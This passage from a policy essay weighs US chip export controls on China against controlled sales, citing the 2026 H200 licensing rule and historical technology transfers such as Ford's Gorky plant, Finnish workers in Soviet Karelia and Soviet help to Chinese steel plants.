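Even in the example, where the rival eventually gains, it adds about a third less compute in total over the first five years. If those years matter most, the controls have still benefited the supplier, but if the contest lasts for twenty years, they were probably a mistake.

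### Two replies

Advocates of denial, including Anthropic, answer that China was already seeking self-sufficiency before the controls. In the example, this means r is close to 1, because the rival was going to build its own industry anyway. Beijing could also guarantee a market itself by ordering Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, and cite the AI company DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on relatively few chips. But much of their evidence that China is innovative comes from solar cells, batteries and high-speed rail, which became Chinese strengths without a comparable American embargo. That suggests China would have pursued chips in any case, a possibility Lind and Mastanduno don't really address. Lewis claims that earlier controls on processors inspired China to invest more in its own chip industry,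 but he doesn't try to separate that effect from China's existing ambitions.

The other reply is that a leaky control still raises a rival's costs. Lind and Mastanduno accept this. They say CoCom plausibly helped the West keep its lead by frustrating Soviet efforts, and they quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of the weaker chips Nvidia made for China to match 1,000 of its best. But they don't think the extra cost is decisive. The Soviet Union was behind for decades and still posed a serious military threat, and they think China too can build capabilities that are good enough to be dangerous. Lewis likewise grants that controls make rival programmes costlier and less capable, but not by enough to make up for the harm the controls do.

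The critics' two arguments are also in some tension, because the easier the controls are to evade, the less they should speed up substitutes. If Chinese companies can easily smuggle in the best foreign chips, Chinese chipmakers don't have a guaranteed market, because their customers can still get something better. A ban tight enough to guarantee that market would also deny China a lot of compute. Both arguments can still be true to a degree, since smuggled chips are expensive and unreliable, and a buyer who has seen Washington ban a chip and then allow it again has good reason to develop a domestic supplier.

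Most critics who want to keep some controls recommend a short list. The Hoover Institution paper argues that the most effective way to defend lead time is to control a limited set of products and intellectual property jointly with other suppliers. Lewis cites the protection of designs for military jet engine parts as a control that worked because it focused on the know-how needed to build them. That is close to what the Bucy panel wanted in 1976.

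## The case for controlled sales: keep the rival dependent

Advocates of controlled sales accept the substitution argument. They reason that if a ban guarantees a rival's chipmakers a market, selling to the rival deprives those chipmakers of that market and the money and practice it would have brought. They conclude that the supplier should sell a good product, withhold the machines and know-how for making it, and let the rival build on the supplier's technology.

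Controlled sales are supposed to benefit the supplier in three ways. Sales to the rival help fund the supplier's next round of research. The rival's programmers write software for the supplier's product, and the more they write, the harder it is for them to switch. And because the rival needs new deliveries, the supplier can threaten to stop them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this policy. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he persuaded President Trump in 2025 to allow sales of the H20 chip by arguing that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if China had none. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

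Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said more crudely that he wanted to sell Chinese companies enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips together with the software and models that run on them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, led the camp in the administration that favoured sales. Supporters of sales didn't propose selling everything. Lisa Su, the head of Nvidia's competitor AMD, said that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled".

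Nvidia profits from the policy Huang recommended, just as Anthropic could profit from the controls it recommends, so neither company's support is much evidence that the policy it recommends works.

### Dependence in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union often remained dependent on technology it had imported or copied. Philip Hanson found that imported chemical plants led to lasting dependence. The Soviet Union bought such plants under Khrushchev and was still buying them under Brezhnev. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno call Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports authoritative.

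This example shows dependence, but it is awkward for advocates of controlled sales because Western firms were selling the Soviet Union whole factories, which the policy would forbid. The dependence must have come largely from the Soviet Union's difficulty in learning from what it bought, not from anything the sellers held back. A buyer better able to learn might have stopped needing the sellers.

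Soviet computing shows another kind of dependence. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, released in 1964. This gave Soviet users access to a large body of existing software, but it tied Soviet designers to decisions IBM had already made. The first of these compatible machines appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation.

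Soviet chipmakers also copied American products. At Zelenograd, a closed city near Moscow that the government built up as its answer to Silicon Valley, scientists worked from technology that agents had smuggled out of California. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, the historian Chris Miller argues that they copied it successfully, but that "copying left them behind the curve" because American firms improved so fast. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a country that copies four-year-old chips will always have a quarter as many transistors per chip as the leader.

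Miller blames more than copying. American chipmakers had a huge civilian market and could use cheap labour in Southeast Asia and expertise in Europe and Japan, while Zelenograd's main customer was the Soviet military.

The chip and computer cases show that a rival can get stuck following someone else's designs, but they happened under an embargo. The United States got a dependent rival without selling to it, but also without the revenue or leverage that controlled sales are meant to bring. IBM earned nothing from the Soviet copies and had no deliveries to cut off. The cases also count against critics of broad controls, who expect a ban to push a rival towards its own inventions, because the Soviet Union responded mostly by copying.

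### The January 2026 rule

The H200 is a closer test, since Washington allowed the sale of a finished chip while continuing to restrict chipmaking equipment. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Until then BIS had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States, on these conditions:

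- The chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, the measure on which US chip controls are based, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
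- The exporter must show that the sales won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The sale must comply with the existing restrictions on military users and uses.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that forbidden users can't rent the chips over a network.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they leave.

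The easier review applied only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, BIS would still presume that the licence should be denied. Sending the chips through the United States also let the US government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News.

These conditions set a maximum on sales, but a policy of dependence also needs a minimum, because selling only a few chips won't take enough business away from Chinese chipmakers to hold them back. BIS said the conditions were meant to protect American supply and keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and it didn't mention dependence.

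### What Beijing did

Chinese officials had already shown how they might react. After Lutnick's 2025 remark about addiction, they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. The remark was especially offensive in China because it recalled the opium trade Britain forced on the country in the nineteenth century.

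In December 2025, soon after Trump's announcement, Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence, according to Particle News' *Congress demands H200 export rationale*. In January, the month BIS eased its policy, Chinese customs agents were told to block H200 imports (Jordamøn, *Two Can Play at That Game*, 2026). In April, Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

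In the summer, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers, but the American rule favoured chips that went to China. Regulators told the companies they could use Hong Kong, which has its own customs system but counts as part of China under US export rules.

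Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, after disclosures about his personal conduct, and BIS had tightened its rules on overseas data centres the day before Kress's statement. The resignation, the new rules or weak demand from China may have influenced the decision.

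Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The records don't show how many arrived. Assuming Nvidia received $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, its $2.4 billion would have come from roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, about a tenth of the number Washington had approved by May.

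### The buyer has to be willing

So the United States offered sales that would keep China dependent, but China accepted only a little of that dependence. This strategy works only if the rival is willing to stay dependent, and a government that fears its supplier has good reason to refuse.

Suppose better foreign chips are worth $2 billion a year more to a country than domestic ones, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $10 billion. The country should buy the foreign chips as long as it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 2/10, or 20 percent. If it becomes more dependent, so that a cut-off would cost it $40 billion, the threshold falls to 5 percent. In general, it should buy while p < b/L, where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, b is the yearly benefit of the foreign chips and L is the loss from a cut-off.

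L also gives the supplier its leverage. The more the supplier could hurt the rival by stopping sales, the less risk of a cutoff the rival will tolerate, and every threat to stop makes that risk look larger. To keep the rival dependent for long, the supplier must convincingly promise to keep selling, which means giving up the threat to stop. Washington's handling of the H20 has already made such a promise hard to believe.

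Chinese companies and the Chinese government have different incentives in this choice. A company gets most of the benefit of a better chip this year but suffers only part of the harm if the whole country loses its supply. That may be why sellers saw enough demand to seek licences for 3.4 million chips while Beijing was blocking imports.

Beijing can also buy some foreign chips without becoming dependent on them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, argues that limited purchases relieve China's shortage and so give it time to move to domestic chips. In the earlier example of a rival under a ban, suppose the rival's government lets in 20 foreign units of compute in the first year but reserves the rest of the market for domestic chipmakers. The rival then gets 60 units instead of 40, its chipmakers may grow nearly as fast as before, and the supplier earns some revenue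 while creating hardly any dependence.

Advocates of sales can reply that the test came too late. Jordamøn argues that Beijing learned from years of restrictions not to rely on American chips, and that by January 2026 it had already committed money to replacing them. China had launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, and some cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers. If Washington had never restricted chip sales, perhaps Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia and Beijing would have let them.

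The reply is plausible for the companies, but less so for the government, whose push for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Even if it is right about the past, it doesn't help much now, because controlled sales would have to work on a Beijing that remembers the restrictions and expects another ban.

### Chips are also tools

AI developers use chips as production machines. Even if the rival were willing to keep buying chips, selling them while withholding chip factories would therefore give it the means of making AI models, Washington's main worry, and deny it only the means of making chips.

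The main objection to the H200 decision was that the chips would help China's military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Moolenaar (2025), the chairman of the House committee on China, objected in a letter to Lutnick that the chips were "generations beyond" what China could make. The approvals included 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total, for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies with ties to the Chinese military. The Commerce Department replied that its rule imposes significant national security requirements on applicants.

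One reply is that the United States keeps better tools for itself. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that American cloud companies were already running Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips by November 2026. Those chips are two generations newer than the H200. But a Chinese developer choosing chips to train a model compares the H200 with the Chinese chips it could get instead, and the H200 may be much better than those.

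AI developers need new chips all the time, which gives their supplier real leverage, though it takes time to work. Suppose a developer replaces its chips after five years and buys 50 percent more each year than the year before. If its only supplier stops selling, just 8 percent of its chips reach the end of their life in the following year. But the developer had planned to increase its compute by half, so it ends that year with about 38 percent less than it planned. It still keeps the models it has already trained.

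Renting gives the supplier much faster leverage, because a cloud company can shut out a customer within hours. Rhodium Group compares a future in which Washington bargains with China and channels Chinese demand through American cloud companies with one in which it enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences. It estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

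| China's own chip production | Bargaining and rented access | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows weakly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows strongly | 3 times | 5 times |

Advocates of sales would say that the policy affects whether Chinese production is weak or strong. In the most extreme case, access to American compute would guarantee weak production and strict controls would guarantee strong production, and the American advantage in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. On any less extreme assumption, strict controls leave the United States further ahead.

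The estimates stop in 2030 and measure only compute. A rival that had neglected its own chip industry might be much weaker in 2035, and the supplier would have had years of extra revenue. Huang's position is easier to defend over that longer period, and he regards AI that improves AI as another step in the technology's normal development. Amodei expects the next few years to be decisive. If he is right, the sales help the rival when it matters most, and its dependence comes too late to help the supplier much.

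## How much did bought factories and hired engineers add? The Soviet and German record between the wars

Denial, controlled sales and the warnings about substitutes matter much only if foreign help makes a big difference to the country that gets it. The Soviet Union of the early 1930s is a good test because it bought production technology on a scale few states have matched, and economists have recently measured the result in one industry.

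### Buying an industry

In the 1920s the Soviet government let some foreign firms run plants on its territory. In 1928 it began the First Five-Year Plan, Stalin's programme of rapid industrialisation, and replaced these arrangements with technical assistance contracts. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) reports that foreign engineers designed several hundred industrial projects between 1928 and 1934, and that thousands of Soviet specialists trained in the United States or under American experts at home. It puts the help from American firms alone at about $250 million, or 1.2 percent of Soviet GDP in 1928, which is less than 0.2 percent a year when spread over seven years.

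The burden on Soviet citizens was much heavier than this share suggests. The government earned its foreign currency by exporting timber, oil and grain. According to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine* (2024), it drove peasants mercilessly to gather the grain and cut the wood. Millions died in the famine of 1932–33, which Markevich and Santavirta attribute partly to the failure to modernise agriculture.

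Washington didn't recognise the Soviet government until 1933, so much of the buying went through Amtorg, a Soviet trading company in Manhattan. Amtorg sent people to Detroit in 1928 to see car factories, and it signed the contract with Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had designed Ford's Highland Park and River Rouge plants. The timing suited the Soviets, because the stock market crash had just stopped building work in the United States when Kahn's firm signed its main Soviet contract in January 1930. The historian Claire Zimmerman calls the commission "a lifeline for the firm" in an article on the blog Architectaia (2019).

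Most American firms had no interest in doing business with the Soviets, as the historian Kristy Ironside points out in Lichtenstein, Ironside and colleagues (2022), *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-28*, a set of reviews of Stefan Link's book on Ford's methods abroad. Anti-communist politicians in Congress were also investigating Soviet trade and espionage. This didn't matter much to Soviet buyers, because they needed only one good supplier in each industry.

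### Kahn's office in Moscow

Kahn's first Soviet project was a tractor plant at Stalingrad. According to Buck-Morss (2015), his firm made the building in sections in Detroit and shipped it in 1929, and American engineers supervised the assembly. She says the plant was to make Ford's Fordson tractor, but American Heritage reports that International Harvester supplied the design and the technical advisers.

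The January 1930 contract was much larger. Time's *Architects to Russia* reported that Kahn's firm would spend two years supervising some 1,500 Soviet architects and engineers as they designed car, truck, tractor and other factories. Only 25 of Kahn's own staff worked in the Moscow office. Buck-Morss quotes their chief engineer as saying that by the end of the second year they controlled 3,000 designers in Moscow and seven branch offices.

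The University of Michigan's *Built in the U.S.S.R. by Detroit* gives larger totals: more than 1,200 US-based architects, engineers, designers and foremen, upwards of 500 factories in three years, and more than 3,000 Soviet staff trained. That is about three factories a week, and 120 Soviet designers for each of the 25 Americans, so Kahn's people can't have designed all those buildings or taught all those designers in the ordinary sense. They probably set standard methods and checked other people's drawings, while most of the 1,200 Americans worked elsewhere. The chief engineer said that his unit "controlled" the 3,000, which doesn't mean that all of them learned the trade.

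Even if only a third of them did, a two-year contract would have given the Soviet Union 1,000 people who could lay out a modern factory, and the country could keep using them after the Americans went home.

### Ford and the car plant at Gorky

Ford signed a contract on 31 May 1929 to help build a plant at Nizhny Novgorod (renamed Gorky in 1932) and a smaller assembly plant in Moscow. In return, the Soviet government promised to buy 72,000 unassembled cars and trucks, plus spare parts, over nine years for about $30 million, according to the History.com article *Ford signs agreement with Soviet Union*. That is a little over $400 per vehicle, including parts.

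The Ford deal combined most of the channels the Bucy panel later ranked as most effective. *Assembly Line at Ford Motor Company Moscow Plant, 1930*, a photograph note from The Henry Ford museum, says that Ford provided detailed drawings of the buildings and equipment and sent engineers and foremen to oversee construction and startup. Several hundred Soviet and Ford foremen and engineers temporarily changed places. Ford charged no royalties on its patents and let foreign delegations return to River Rouge whenever they wanted to update their knowledge.

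The Austin Company of Cleveland took on the construction. *Austin's Austingrad*, in Time, reported a $50 million contract to build a new city for 25,000 people beside the plant within 15 months. The main plant started production in January 1932, more than two years after Austin took the job. Soviet newspapers cited in *Building the "Soviet Detroit"* (1990), a history of the project, complained that imported goods were a month late, building materials were missing, and nobody yet knew in October 1930 how many workers the new factories would need. Workers kept leaving to look for food and better housing. Meanwhile, planners raised the annual target from 100,000 vehicles to 140,000.

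Assembly from imported parts began much earlier, in February 1930. Soviet officials then insisted that the Ford supervisor take a two-month holiday on the Black Sea, until they were sure the assembly plants would run without him. This was a sensible test, but assembling parts takes much less skill than making them, and the Soviets had to wait two more years to make their own.

Ford lost money on the deal, at least on paper, because the Soviets bought fewer than half of the vehicles they had promised to. But Ford was replacing the Model A with V-8 cars, and the deal let it sell $3 million worth of equipment that it would otherwise have scrapped. The Soviet Union therefore received a complete system for mass-producing a car that Ford was about to drop, which was still a very large step for a country that had no mass-produced car.

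### Breakdowns, and then tanks

The new factories worked badly at first. The Stalingrad plant began making tractors in 1930 with about 380 American engineers and foremen, and soon became known for poor quality, late deliveries and mishandled machines. Many of its workers had never seen an electric light. Soviet tractors had leaking radiators, loose bearings and broken valve springs, and farm workers treated them roughly. One American instructor thought tractors that could have done ten years of hard work would last only three seasons. If he was right, 100 of them did about as much work over their lives as 30 well-kept ones, so counts of tractors built overstate what the country gained.

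The Gorky plant wasted materials and turned out poor work. Ford's method of flow production depends on every station keeping the same pace, but Soviet managers encouraged individual workers to break output records, so parts piled up at one station while the next stood idle. Stepan Dybets, a former emigrant to the United States who had led the effort to bring Ford's technology to the Soviet Union, died in Stalin's purges, which hit people with foreign connections especially hard.

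Results improved after a few years of practice. The ingot-rolling mill at Magnitogorsk, a steel complex in the Urals that American and German firms helped to build, broke down constantly in 1934, but by 1935 it could handle all the steel that the furnaces supplied. John Scott, an American welder who worked there, estimated that in 1938 the wider regional scheme was producing only about 45 percent of its planned output, yet Magnitogorsk was making more pig iron than Czechoslovakia, Italy and Poland combined. Most of these projects likewise produced a great deal that the country couldn't make before, while falling far short of plans that nobody could have met.

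The plants also turned out to be military assets. Gorky made tanks after 1941, and *Rethinking the Ford-Nazi Connection* (Link, 2011) describes its assembly lines as crucial to that work. The tractor works at Stalingrad and Chelyabinsk also made tanks. During the war, managers at Gorky and elsewhere cut back the record-breaking campaigns, and flow production worked better than it had in peacetime.

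Ford had sold a plant for passenger cars and light trucks, and 12 years later the plant was making arms for the Red Army. This is a clear example of what the Bucy panel worried about. But the Red Army was fighting Germany, and the United States was sending it weapons and supplies as an ally. If the American government had blocked the Ford contract in 1929 to weaken a possible enemy, it would have weakened its most important partner in 1942.

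### Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen in Germany

Nazi Germany spent much less foreign currency on American know-how than the Soviet Union did. Ford had a plant in Cologne, and General Motors owned the carmaker Opel. Strict controls on money leaving the country trapped the two companies' profits, so they reinvested in Germany and followed state directives, which in time drew them into rearmament. The American parents had more to lose than Germany did, because their factories and profits were within Hitler's reach, whereas the usual worry is that the host country will depend on a foreign subsidiary.

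The Volkswagen project shows how hiring can get around a refusal to sell. German carmakers were reluctant to build Hitler's cheap "people's car", so his economic adviser asked American companies for help. A delegation from Hamburg met Henry Ford and his production chief, Charles Sorensen, in Dearborn in 1934, but Sorensen wasn't persuaded and the plan collapsed. Volkswagen's own chronicle, *1937 to 1945*, says that three directors and staff from Ferdinand Porsche's firm spent four weeks in the Detroit area from June 1937, buying special machinery and recruiting German-American experts who worked at Ford.

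One recruit, Fritz Kuntze, had left Germany in the 1920s and run the power plant at River Rouge. By August he had sketched the new factory, with three production halls along a canal and its own foundry, forge, rolling mill and glass works, much like River Rouge. Link describes a stream of German-American engineers and skilled workers from across the Midwest, but doesn't say how many came.

The factory produced far fewer cars than planned. The planners wanted 150,000 in the first year after the opening, 300,000 in the second and 450,000 in the third. The factory had built none when war began in September 1939, and by 1945 it had made 630 of the civilian saloons. Its total wartime output, mostly military vehicles, was 66,285, less than half of the first year's target.

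That is weak evidence of how much the Americans' knowledge helped, since the government switched the plant to repairing aircraft and making wings and fuel tanks before the car lines could start. The company also relied on forced labour from 1940, and by 1944 forced labourers made up two-thirds of its workforce. Germany already had a strong engineering industry, so it's harder to tell what the foreigners added there than in the Soviet Union.

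### Sutton's catalogue

Antony Sutton, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, made the largest claim for the foreign contribution to Soviet industry. In *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development, 1917 to 1930* (1968) and two later volumes, he traced the foreign origins of plants, machines and designs sector by sector, and argued that Soviet technology was overwhelmingly Western.

His evidence for the extent of the contracts has held up well. Markevich and Santavirta still refer readers to his 1971 volume for a detailed account of the technical assistance agreements, and the projects described above are consistent with it. But they don't treat his work as settling how much the contracts raised output. Researchers in the 1970s tried case studies like Sutton's, simulations of the Soviet economy and statistical estimates of national production, and got conflicting results. In 1979 the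 US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that it might be better to examine industries one at a time, but that the necessary information was very hard to get.

Sutton's catalogue establishes where the equipment came from, but not how much it added to output. Suppose a sawmill with a Canadian design and Canadian saws makes 100 planks a day, and the same workers would have made 60 with the best equipment and methods available at home. The technology is entirely foreign, but foreign help added only 40 planks. To estimate the 60, a researcher has to find similar mills that received no foreign help.

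His method can also miss part of the benefit. An engineer who trains under Americans at one plant and then redesigns another with Soviet machines may not show up in a list of foreign equipment, and neither will a worker who learned to maintain a saw properly. Sutton thought the Soviet Union was fairly good at circulating information about foreign techniques but very slow to adapt its equipment and materials to them. That would make the benefit outside the assisted plants small but not zero.

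### The Finns in Karelia

Markevich and Santavirta found a set of similar mills in Soviet Karelia, a forested region on the Finnish border. The region's leaders were Finnish exiles who wanted to modernise the timber industry, which earned the Soviet Union foreign currency, and to strengthen Finnish culture in a region with a Russian majority. In 1930 they proposed recruiting from the roughly 400,000 Finns in North America, many of whom had lost their jobs in the Depression.

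The scheme, called Karelian Technical Aid, had offices in New York and Toronto. Between 1931 and 1933 it brought over more than 5,000 loggers, mechanics, drivers and other workers on two-year contracts. They came with tractors, trucks, saws and thousands of Canadian axes. They also taught, and a course at one of the logging camps gave about 100 students 200 hours of theory and 600 of practice. By the end of 1935 some 500 people from Karelia and other regions had qualified as junior forestry managers. Soviet factories began copying the tools, including the Canadian axe, which became known as the "Onegan" axe.

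For comparison, Markevich and Santavirta used the neighbouring Northern Region, which also specialised in timber but received none of the recruits. They collected accounts for 384 wood-processing enterprises in the two regions from 1925 to 1938, with gaps for 1929–31 and 1935–36, and counted an enterprise as exposed if recruits had settled within 15 kilometres of it. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

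log(output per worker) = enterprise effect + year effect + controls + β × (exposed, after 1932)

The enterprise effect absorbs anything permanent about a mill, such as a good location. The year effect absorbs anything that hit every mill at once, such as a change in the national plan. β is the extra change in the exposed mills. For instance, if output per worker had doubled near the recruits and risen by 25 percent elsewhere, the ratio would be 2/1.25 = 1.6, a gain of 60 percent. The estimate of β is 0.48, and e^0.48 is about 1.62, so the estimated gain is about 62 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 percent to 117 percent, so the evidence for a large gain is stronger than the evidence for that exact figure.

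The two groups of mills had followed similar paths in the 1920s. The gap opened in 1933 and was still there in 1938, when the data end, even though at least 2,300 of the North Americans had left by the end of 1935 and the purges removed others. The recruits were at most 8 percent of the industry's workforce. If local workers had been no more productive than before, each recruit would have had to do the work of nearly nine locals to account for the whole gain. Most of the gain must have come from what the local workers learned and from the tools that stayed behind.

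Officials might have sent the recruits to mills that were about to improve anyway, so Markevich and Santavirta used restrictions that the secret police tried to impose on where foreigners could live. The police, who opposed the scheme, wanted no North Americans near the White Sea Canal, which prisoners were building, or in two districts with a strategic road and harbour. They also generally disliked having foreigners close to the border. Because these concerns were unrelated to how well a sawmill ran, the differences in exposure they caused should show the recruits' effect without bias from how officials chose mills.

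| Estimate | Gain in output per worker |
|---|---|
| Wood processing, main estimate | 62 percent |
| Same, allowing for capital per worker | 53 percent |
| Same as main, without adjusting for forced labour and other policies | about 35 percent |
| Wood processing, using police restrictions and distance from the border | 98 percent |
| All industries | 32 percent |
| All industries, allowing for a bad year in 1932 | no reliable gain |

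The test based on the police is reassuring, but weaker than its estimate of 98 percent suggests. Officials only partly obeyed the police, and the directives alone give a gain of 90 percent with an interval that includes zero. Most of the test's precision comes from distance to the border, but mills farther from the border also had more capital per worker, so distance was somewhat related to how they ran. I read the test as evidence that the 62 percent isn't a product of favouritism, but not that the true figure is 98 percent.

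The unadjusted estimate matters more than Markevich and Santavirta suggest. They think it is too low because Soviet statistics left out prisoners' labour. This is plausible because uncounted prisoners would distort output per worker, but the size of the gain then depends a good deal on how well one can correct for labour that the government hid.

The scheme was also profitable. By one estimate, output would have been more than a third lower without the foreign recruits, while the wage bill would have fallen by only 18.5 percent. The scheme would have stayed profitable even if the recruits had earned 3.8 times as much.

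### Who learned the most

The mills' gain was 39 percent in a sub-district with average literacy, but 94 percent where literacy was 11 percentage points higher. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, although literacy is a crude measure of that capacity and the difference is only weakly statistically significant.

Language mattered as well. The recruits spoke Finnish and hardly any Russian, so most local Russians couldn't understand them. Karelians could, because Karelian is close to Finnish. But Karelians were also less likely to be literate, so the benefit of a shared language appears only in comparisons between places with the same literacy. In those comparisons, Markevich and Santavirta find that an extra 21 percentage points of Finnish, Karelian or Veps speakers raised output per worker by roughly another 25 percent. Where literacy was average and nobody spoke these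 languages, they find no gain.

Soviet agents recruiting skilled workers in Detroit looked especially for Russian speakers, and the Germans looked for German speakers, presumably for the same reason. For a supplier deciding what to withhold, the Karelian result suggests that the same engineers help a rival far more if its workforce is educated and can talk to them.

### From one industry to a whole economy

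The Karelian gain can't simply be applied to Soviet industry as a whole. In Markevich and Santavirta's data, the effect across all industries disappears once they account for how badly exposed enterprises outside timber were doing in 1932. Part of the reason may be that the foreigners had special shops and higher pay during severe shortages, which could have left less for workers in other industries. If so, some of the gain in timber was offset by losses in those industries.

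Logging was also an unusually easy industry to help. Soviet loggers were far behind, the tools were simple, and a new axe or a better sledge could help within weeks. A car plant, by contrast, needs hundreds of suppliers that all deliver on time, and Gorky lacked them. Other programmes brought smaller gains than logging did: about 15 percent six years after the Soviet Union began transferring steel technology to China in the 1950s, and 5 to 10 percent in typical modern experiments with business training.

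Even if Sutton was right about how far Western technology reached, and every industry gained as much from it as Karelian timber did, output per worker without foreign help would have been 1/1.62, or about 62 percent, of its actual level. On these generous assumptions, foreign technology would account for about 38 percent of Soviet industrial output per worker, which is a large share but well short of nearly all of it.

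For Gorky or Stalingrad the right figure could be much higher, because the Soviets had no method of their own for mass-producing cars or tractors. Without Ford, Kahn and International Harvester, they might have built a smaller plant, used a German or Italian supplier, or waited several years, and there is no comparison region to show which. National statistics don't help much either. Output per industrial worker fell during the First Five-Year Plan, when the foreigners were most numerous, then rose quickly from 1933. The help may have paid off once the plants were running, or Soviet industry may simply have been recovering from the chaos of building everything at once.

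Karelia's advantage had mostly disappeared by 1959. Output per worker in its wood-processing industry was by then about the same as in Arkhangelsk and Vologda, two of the three provinces that had succeeded the Northern Region. In Komi, the most remote of the three, it was still a third lower than in Karelia. Markevich and Santavirta take this as a sign that the new methods spread slowly outwards from Karelia. If they are right, a few thousand foreign workers gave Karelia a lead of at least five years, and most of its neighbours had caught up within 26 years.

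## What carries the know-how: machines, papers or people?

The Finns who went to Karelia brought saws and axes as well as skills, so we can't tell from the mills there whether the tools or the skills mattered more. People who write export controls need to know this, because if engineers carry most of the know-how, a government that licenses every machine but lets engineers travel freely will miss the main way it spreads.

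Giorcelli and Li (2026) tried to separate the effects of machines from those of training in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, using records of steel plants that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s. Few studies address the question so directly, but the results need unusual caution. In December 2026 a leading journal retracted another of Michela Giorcelli's studies, on postwar Italy, after the journal's editor lost confidence in the findings.

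### Chinese steel plants and the break with Moscow

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. Between 1952 and 1957 they agreed on a series of industrial clusters, each meant to copy existing Soviet factories. These became known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. Giorcelli and Li put their total value at $80 billion in 2020 prices, nearly 46 percent of China's GDP in 1949. China paid for most of it, since the Soviet Union lent only a tenth of what Beijing asked for and charged world prices for the machinery.

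Each steel plant was to receive Soviet machines and blueprints, and then Soviet experts for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning methods. They taught supervisors statistics and quality control, and showed technicians how to run the equipment.

Almost all the Soviet help came late. Soviet factories had to make the equipment to order and lacked the capacity, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. Interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the new plants started up with old Chinese machinery. In July 1960, as the alliance broke down over politics and ideology, Moscow suddenly stopped all deliveries and recalled its experts, who took their technical materials with them. By then, 98 of the 304 steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received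 neither.

Three Chinese plants meant to copy the same Soviet blast furnace works received different amounts of Soviet help. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts reached Baotou in 1958, but Moscow recalled them before they got to Tangshan. Giorcelli and Li quote the American steel specialist Gardner Clark, who described Baotou as a modern complex with systematic quality control. At Tangshan, he wrote, workers copied Soviet designs without thinking and scrapped an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still running on its old equipment.

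To compare the three groups, Giorcelli and Li estimate an equation much like the one for the Karelian mills:

log(steel output) = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training

They estimate β and γ separately for each year, from five years before the Soviet help to 40 years after it. β is the difference between plants that received only machines and plants that received nothing, and γ is the extra gain from training.

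The machines made no measurable difference for two years. After seven years, the machines-only plants were making 12 percent more steel than the unaided ones. That advantage then shrank, and after 20 years Giorcelli and Li could not distinguish it from zero. The trained plants were 7.9 percent ahead of the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 percent ahead after 20 and 48.7 percent ahead after 40. Productivity, meaning steel output relative to workers, equipment and materials, followed much the same pattern.

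A plant that grows 1 percent a year faster than another will open a gap of nearly 50 percent in 40 years, since 1.01^40 is about 1.49. The training therefore only had to make the plants slightly better at improving, provided that the advantage lasted.

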